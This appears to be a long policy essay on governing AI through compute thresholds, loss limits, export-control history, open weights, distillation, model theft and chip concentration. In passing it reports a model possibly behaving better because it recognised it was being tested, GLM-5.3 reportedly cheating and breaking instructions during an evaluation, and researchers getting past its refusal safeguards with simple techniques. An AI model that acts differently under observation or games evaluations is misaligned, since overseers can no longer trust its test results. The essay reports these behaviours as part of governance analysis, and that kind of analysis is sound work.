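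Training compute also becomes a less reliable sign of danger as it gets cheaper. GPT-3, the most capable language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that runs on a good laptop, took about 7 × 10²³. A threshold low enough to cover GPT-3 in 2020 would later have covered many modest models for translation, customer service or academic research.

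In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models would cross the legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 would cross the 10²⁵ threshold. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore roughly double the number of models covered. They also considered a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run to date, and expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload stable. But because a relative threshold rises with the frontier, developers can reproduce a given ability below it even sooner than below a fixed one. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves sixfold, the threshold rises 30-fold a year relative to the compute that ability requires. An ability that first appeared in the largest run could then be reproduced below the threshold after about eight months. A relative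 threshold is therefore useful to an agency concerned with what the leading developers will discover next, but of little use for monitoring everyone else as they catch up.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) recommends that governments leave small-scale computing alone and periodically revisit which computing technologies they control, partly because algorithms and hardware improve. A regulator can follow both recommendations as long as dangerous abilities need industrial quantities of compute, but the two begin to conflict as the compute needed falls. The paper also lists specialized models with dangerous abilities as a limit of compute governance, since these may need little compute from the start.

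### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them considerably less, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. Anthropic's models were therefore much closer to escaping the thresholds than most outsiders had thought. An earlier hint came in 2025, when Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note that Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added, however, that future models would be much bigger.

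McCandlish argued that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms, and that this progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him as saying that relying on this threshold alone had left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. It expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently. At sixfold yearly gains, the lower threshold would offset about 15 months of progress.

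Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further the same day. By 机器之心's account, he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending supports his view. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than 2 percent of the nearly $10 billion that the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A threshold for single runs therefore misses most of the computing a frontier developer depends on, but an inspector who counted the company's chips would see it.

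In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter added that covert projects would be easier than the planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

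Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more. Nesov guessed that the models below 10²⁶ FLOP were probably Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, were above it, as Opus 5.5 probably was. How much this would damage an agreement would depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

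This is a fair reading of the statement, but it does little to support the threshold. By Nesov's own figures, training a copy of the June model in December would take an amount of compute right at California's threshold. With sixfold efficiency gains a year, the compute needed would fall below even 10²⁵ FLOP about 15 months later.

The outlook is better for agreements that monitor chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP still occupies 10,000 H100s for about a month, or 1,000 of them for most of a year, and the owner of 10,000 chips is fairly easy to notice. The disclosure therefore weakens the case for a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP more than the case for monitoring large clusters. Inspectors would, however, have to monitor smaller clusters, and for longer, than many proposals assumed.

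### Gains from reinforcement learning and longer inference

Even an accurate count of training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Developers now train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as math problems or programming assignments, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The EU and California count every operation in both stages equally, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add much more to a model's practical abilities than one spent on further pretraining.

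The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He cites a graph OpenAI published of how well its models predict text after pretraining, in which he found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period, which may distort the comparison. But his conclusion is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning.

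None of the three laws counts inference compute. A user can have a model think for longer, generate hundreds of answers and keep the best one, or connect it to a web browser and other software. Watson warns in *Beyond Compute* that such methods can create a false sense of security about models well below the thresholds. As described earlier, cutting inference compute tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. This trade should also work in reverse, so a developer who stays under a threshold by training with a tenth of the compute could make up the loss by using roughly three to ten times as much compute on each answer. That would be expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but a group that needs to solve one problem, such as finding a way into a particular network, could easily afford it.

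Watson's remedy is a weighted score with thirteen components. Training compute counts for 7 percent, inference requirements for 9, autonomy for 11, and deceptiveness for 8. The list is a useful reminder of what compute leaves out, but it would make a poor legal test. Watson does not derive the weights from data, and regulators could not score a model for deceptiveness before the model existed. A harmless model with moderate marks on every component might also outscore a specialized one that is very good at designing toxins.

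### Limits based on loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a simpler replacement on November 22, 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. To measure this, a developer gives the model a passage it has never seen and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

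*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, *L*, so the two contain the same information. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values are better for both.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it measures the result of pretraining instead of an input. A limit based on loss still applies if a new algorithm reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute. Pachocki also likes loss because one number summarizes a broad range of abilities, it does not hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

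A passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) predicts further transformative capabilities at a pretraining loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would reach the predicted range in early 2027.

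In his reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale:

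| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so their figures are comparable only within each company. Among the OpenAI models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. A compute threshold might well have failed in the same way, since GPT-4.5's lower loss came from its larger size. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but sets no upper limit on its abilities.

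Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or add other training objectives, with little effect on the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would spot this at once, but might miss subtler versions.

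Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Flaws in reinforcement learning tasks can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers want. In automated audits of four recent Claude models given the same post-training, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it noticed the test.

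The objections about reinforcement learning seem stronger than those about measurement. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. But auditors could measure loss per character instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They support Pachocki's proposal as a start, though they find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also warn of an overhang, in which companies under a cap would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in training, and capabilities could jump if those algorithms leaked or a company abandoned the agreement.

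Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. When developers cooperate, this combination would be much more informative than a count of operations. If a developer hides a project, an international agency can estimate its compute from its chips and electricity use, but cannot measure the model's loss or test its abilities. The agency would therefore probably need a compute threshold to decide where to look, and the other measurements to decide what to do about a model it had found.

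### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States spent the 1990s trying to keep a computing threshold up to date. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies had restricted sales of fast computers to the Soviet bloc because weapons designers and codebreakers needed them. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they could calculate from its specifications. In early 1994, the Clinton administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500.

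A fuller revision took effect in January 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers, from close allies, which could buy almost anything, to states such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing. The difficult cases were in Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters needed a license to sell to military users there above 2,000 MTOPS and to civilian users above 7,000. Those levels lasted three and a half years, and the revisions that followed came much faster:

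| Decision | Tier 3, civilian users | Tier 3, military users |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military threshold rose 95-fold in six years, a little more than doubling each year on average. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure, adjusted peak performance.

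The 1996 levels drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They argued that where a threshold could work depended on two quantities. The first was the performance that important military applications required. The second was the performance of the most powerful computers whose spread the government could no longer realistically prevent, which they called the lower bound of controllability. A computer became uncontrollable when it was small and cheap, manufacturers sold it in large numbers through dealers, and buyers could install and upgrade it without the manufacturer's help. A threshold below this bound would burden exporters without stopping anyone. A higher threshold could do some good, provided that some military applications needed performance above it.

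The study estimated the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and projected that it would reach about 7,000 by 1997. Many national security applications needed either about 7,000 MTOPS or at least 10,000, so the study argued that controls could still work for a while. In 1998, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected that the study had little empirical evidence that such machines were uncontrollable and had not examined what countries of concern could do with them.

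In 1996, Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories, without a license. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to Tier 3 countries, and requiring officials to check on each machine after delivery. Any change the president made to the notification level could take effect only after six months. Within two years, an office server with two ordinary Intel processors could exceed 2,000 MTOPS. In 1999, Apple ran a television advertisement boasting that the US government classified its new Power Mac G4 as a weapon.

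Buyers could also link several uncontrolled machines into a cluster faster than any single computer they could buy without a license. Partly for this reason, the General Accounting Office had concluded by the end of 2000 that the MTOPS system was outdated and ineffective. AI developers could get around a rule that applies only to large clusters in much the same way, by spreading a training run over several small sites.

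Washington had to raise its threshold because ordinary products kept overtaking it. An AI regulator faces the same pressure, since better chips let more people afford a training run of any given size. But better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which requires the regulator to lower the threshold. In the Stanford study's terms, the performance that military applications needed in the 1990s changed fairly slowly, and the lower bound rose toward it. With AI, the requirement falls while the lower bound rises.

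The erosion formula can include both the fall in the compute a dangerous ability requires and the rise in the compute a group can hide. Suppose a group could assemble 1,000 H100s without anyone noticing. Running at 40 percent of top speed for a year, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is the lower bound of controllability in this example. Suppose also that better chips raise this bound 1.4-fold a year and that a dangerous ability now needs 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic gains cut that requirement sixfold a year, it would fall to the bound after about a year. If they cut it threefold, that would take about 17 months. From then on, any threshold low enough to cover the ability would be too low to enforce against a group trying to hide.

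## How capabilities spread by copying: open weights, distillation and theft

A group that wants a dangerous ability may not need to hide a training run, because somebody else may already have done the training. The group can download a published model, train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, or steal a model its developer meant to keep private. All three cost much less than developing the ability, and inspectors who look only for very large training runs would miss them.

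### What each route costs

Downloading a model with open weights is the cheapest way to copy its capabilities. A model has open weights if its developer has published them for anyone to run and alter. The file is free, so the user pays only for hardware and electricity. A model with up to about 40 billion weights fits on a gaming card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). If each weight is compressed to half a byte, which is common, the file is 1.4 terabytes and would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. A university can afford that many, and a small firm can rent them by the hour, although serving millions of users would take far more.

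In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of running different models for one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. The attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The developer of a closed model, which users reach only through the company's own servers, can monitor users, ban some of them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public.

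Distillation costs more, because the developer has to collect the stronger model's answers and train on them. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to turn a small Meta model into a chatbot, Alpaca, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In 2025, another academic group trained a model on 1,000 questions and a Google model's reasoning for each. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model did well at competition mathematics. Both groups started from open-weight models that other companies had already paid to pretrain.

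Copying a frontier model's broad abilities takes many more answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also reports federal findings that major Chinese developers collected American models' outputs through proxy networks and fake accounts.

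It is unclear how much of the original model's ability a distilled model keeps. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, said that models distilled this way look comparable on select benchmarks but do not match the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* argues that this is no longer consistently true. Its example is GLM-5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6 and which then beat Opus 4.6 on a private test of finding and exploiting real security flaws. This is only one test, and the distillation is unproven. But a distilled model can surpass the original if its developer adds other kinds of training, so the memorandum's reassurance seems too strong. The original model's provider can close suspicious accounts, but it cannot take back the answers it has already given or a model trained on them.

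Theft can give the thief an exact copy of the original model. Its cost depends on how well the developer guards the file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, sorted attackers into five groups, from amateurs with budgets of up to $1,000 to state operations with up to $1 billion. The largest of these budgets is about a tenth of Anthropic's recent quarterly spending on compute. To run the model, the thief then needs the same hardware as someone who downloads an open model of that size.

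The owner cannot undo a theft either, though a thief who wants an advantage has a reason to keep the weights private. Leaks can spread much further. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

### Why inspectors cannot account for copies

Nuclear inspectors treat uranium and plutonium rather as auditors treat cash. For each plant and period, they work out

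material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. If somebody diverts that much, the closing stock is short by that amount, although measurement errors can hide smaller losses.

If someone copies a model's weights, the original file is still there, so the closing stock is unchanged and the formula gives zero, however many copies exist. A state that puts its enriched uranium into one bomb can't put it into another, but anyone with a set of weights can pass on a complete copy and keep their own. An agency could register every authorized copy of a model, but it could never infer from the register that there were no others.

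The agency therefore has to act before the first copy gets out. The sooner someone else publishes an equally good model, the less the agency gains by acting in time.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that small models running on a single gaming card, an Nvidia RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, according to the copy of the finding on Longterm Wiki. The comparison used four measures, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

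Epoch AI estimates that the best open models of any size lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, slightly more than the three months it estimated in October 2025. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and counted the days since the best model in the world was last not significantly better on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the other model in at least 5 percent of the samples.

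When Epoch AI replaced the generous five percent margin with a requirement that the open model score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is typical. It came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6, between GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), both released the previous November.

Benchmark scores probably make open models look closer to the leading closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train toward a public test, knowingly or not. The lag was also longer than the four-month average on a less familiar test, which asks models to reason about photographs of furniture assembly. Open models trailed by about seven months on it, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The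 leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and no outside index includes those.

An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable, if the frontier is moving fast. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model by then scored 60.

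Tests can also underestimate open models, because testers usually use a model as released, while a determined user can train it further or connect it to better software. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what open models can do for this reason.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The lag on the specific ability an agency fears is more useful to it than an average lag across many abilities. Hacking is the best-documented case. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing.

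AISI found that open models were several months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. It tested them on 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically trained novice to that of an expert, and on longer exercises in which a model must break into a simulated network by itself. One of these exercises has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks and nearly seven months before it on the long exercises. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would repeat the much larger jump that Mythos Preview had made.

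Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company had let the model practice security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Results that Z.ai published, as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, set it against Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
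|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building working attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. It came closer to matching the older Mythos Preview. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model with comparable abilities had now arrived.

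Z.ai had planned to release the weights two weeks after the announcement, so the restricted ability took a little under five months to become public. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag on Epoch AI's broader index. Six to seven months before the end of August is early 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may still fall a little short of Mythos Preview on that index. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, gives another reason for caution, reporting that the security firm Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in a separate evaluation.

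An open model that matches a restricted one on tests also does not necessarily cause the same harm. By October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw this as a reason to doubt calls for a ban on open models. But a month is a short time, and victims often do not know what software an attacker used. The House committee cites public reports that an intruder who breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. In June, a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) thought most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI at scale. The article also reports that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expected to have an open rival to Anthropic's Fable, a still stronger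 model, by the end of the year.

### The politics of release

Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks. A researcher told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for holding back weights. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model while Z.ai worked on its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks.

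On November 20, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. They consider models harder to deal with than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

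Their case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so a regulator who wanted to stop them using the models would have no sale or shipment to block.

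Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want American developers to offer a competitive open model. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill before Congress with a similar aim. These measures might reduce American dependence on China, but they would increase the supply of capable models that anyone can download.

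China's draft export controls of October 16 would also leave open release largely unrestricted. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalog of controlled exports. It would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The government took comments until November 15, and EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)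 notes that some transfers have required advance registration since the day of the announcement.

The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that a state can't recall what everyone already has. The exclusion for programming interfaces is more questionable. Under it, access to a model doesn't count as a transfer of technology, yet distillation works through that access. The main difficulty for an international agency is that both governments regard open models as a way to win influence, so neither has much reason to let an outside body restrict these models.

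### The case for open release

Open models have advantages that closed models can't easily match. According to AISI, users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a specialized task, and keep using it even if the provider changes or discontinues it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires direct access to the weights, such as studying how a model represents information. Without open models, researchers outside the big companies could do this work only with permission from the companies whose models they study.

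Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. These findings help only if maintainers fix the flaws before someone exploits them. But an open model is available to the many maintainers who could not have paid for a closed one or qualified for a restricted program.

Supporters of open release also worry about concentrated power. If the best models are all closed, a few companies and their governments decide who may use them and on what terms. An international agency that licenses models could give more states a say in those decisions, or it could entrench the companies that already have licenses. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration weighed such arguments and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, though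 it advised the government to keep monitoring the risks. That conclusion was reasonable then, but it predates open models that can build working attacks by themselves, so it supports releasing the most capable models less strongly today.

### What an agency could do

An agency could require tests before release. The United States and Britain have already tested one model without such an agency. Their results appeared in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after Moonshot announced the model and shortly before the weights were due, but the two governments had no power to delay the release. An agency with that power could make developers first offer a model through their own servers, then offer it to selected defenders, and publish the weights only after a set period. Its testers would have to examine the model as an attacker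 would use it, with the safeguards removed and some further training.

A rule requiring tests before release would fail for a given level of ability once a single developer outside the rule released a model at that level, since anyone could download it. After GLM-5.3, blocking a second model that is just as good at hacking would achieve little. The rule therefore has to cover every developer that might be first. Today that is a small number of companies, mostly in China and the United States, but the number grows as training gets cheaper. Tests before release are better at delaying the spread of an ability than at preventing it.

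Security standards for weights would cover fewer companies, because only the most capable closed models are worth a costly theft. RAND's study describes five levels of protection. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable states, and RAND judged that no company could yet reach it. One basic measure is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about three months, which gives the company much more time to notice.

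The lag between frontier and open models limits how much security standards can do against misuse. If an open model matches a frontier model five months later, preventing the frontier model's theft keeps its capabilities from criminals for about five months. Security is more useful against a rival state, which might use a stolen frontier model to speed up its own AI research, and for models that companies have not released.

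Safeguards inside open models are the weakest of the three measures so far. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train them to stop refusing. The House committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of compute. Attackers may not need to remove them, since Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques.

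Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. That is much better than refusal training, but the test was modest, because training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 40 percent of top speed would finish in about nine hours. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the question. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

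## What stays scarce: chips, frontier training and large-scale use

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an agency cannot control who has them, but it may still be able to control who runs a million copies at once and who trains the next, more capable model. Both take more hardware than most organizations can get. In 2026 the US government used its power over that hardware and the companies that run it several times.

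### Who makes and owns the chips

An advanced AI chip passes through a series of specialized steps, and some of them have only one important supplier.

| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Manufacture of the most advanced AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan), for nearly all designers |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
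| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon |

Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and those designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026).

Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, even as the cost of any given capability fell. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total by Epoch AI's estimate.

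The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, so an inspector could compare a developer's declarations with its cloud provider's records. But Epoch AI also found that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, though their share is growing, so an agency that watched only those developers would probably miss most of the chips.

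The world's AI computing capacity is also growing fast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, there will be nearly 50 million H100-equivalents by January 2027. A hidden project with 1,000 chips would then hold about one in 50,000 of the world's chips, compared with one in 15,000 a year earlier. Small clusters therefore become easier to miss within the total, though large ones remain as easy to find as before.

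### The price of being first

At around $30,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, excluding the building and electricity. The industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic alone, a developer near the frontier, now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure.

Because of the performance effect, better algorithms have not removed the advantage of the biggest spenders. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems with comparatively little compute. Yet within weeks of announcing K3, the company was reportedly looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to train a much larger successor (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

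Most new dangers should therefore first appear at a handful of companies that an agency can name in advance. Pilz and colleagues make an exception for specialized models that take little compute, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One H100 at 40 percent of top speed could do that in three days.

### Running many copies

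A free model still needs hardware. To produce one token, a model performs about two operations for each weight it uses, so a large open model that uses 50 billion of its weights per token needs about 10¹¹ operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so suppose an H100 reaches a tenth of its top speed, or 10¹⁴ operations a second. It would then produce about 1,000 tokens a second, enough to run 20 agents at 50 tokens a second each.

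A million such agents would need 50,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost $2.4 million a day. Few criminals could pay that, and a cloud company would notice the order. But a group with 36 H100s, twice as many as are needed to hold Kimi K3's weights, could run about 720 agents for $72 an hour. Control over inference can therefore limit very large operations, such as replacing a research workforce or attacking thousands of companies at once, but it does little against a group that wants to attack one company.

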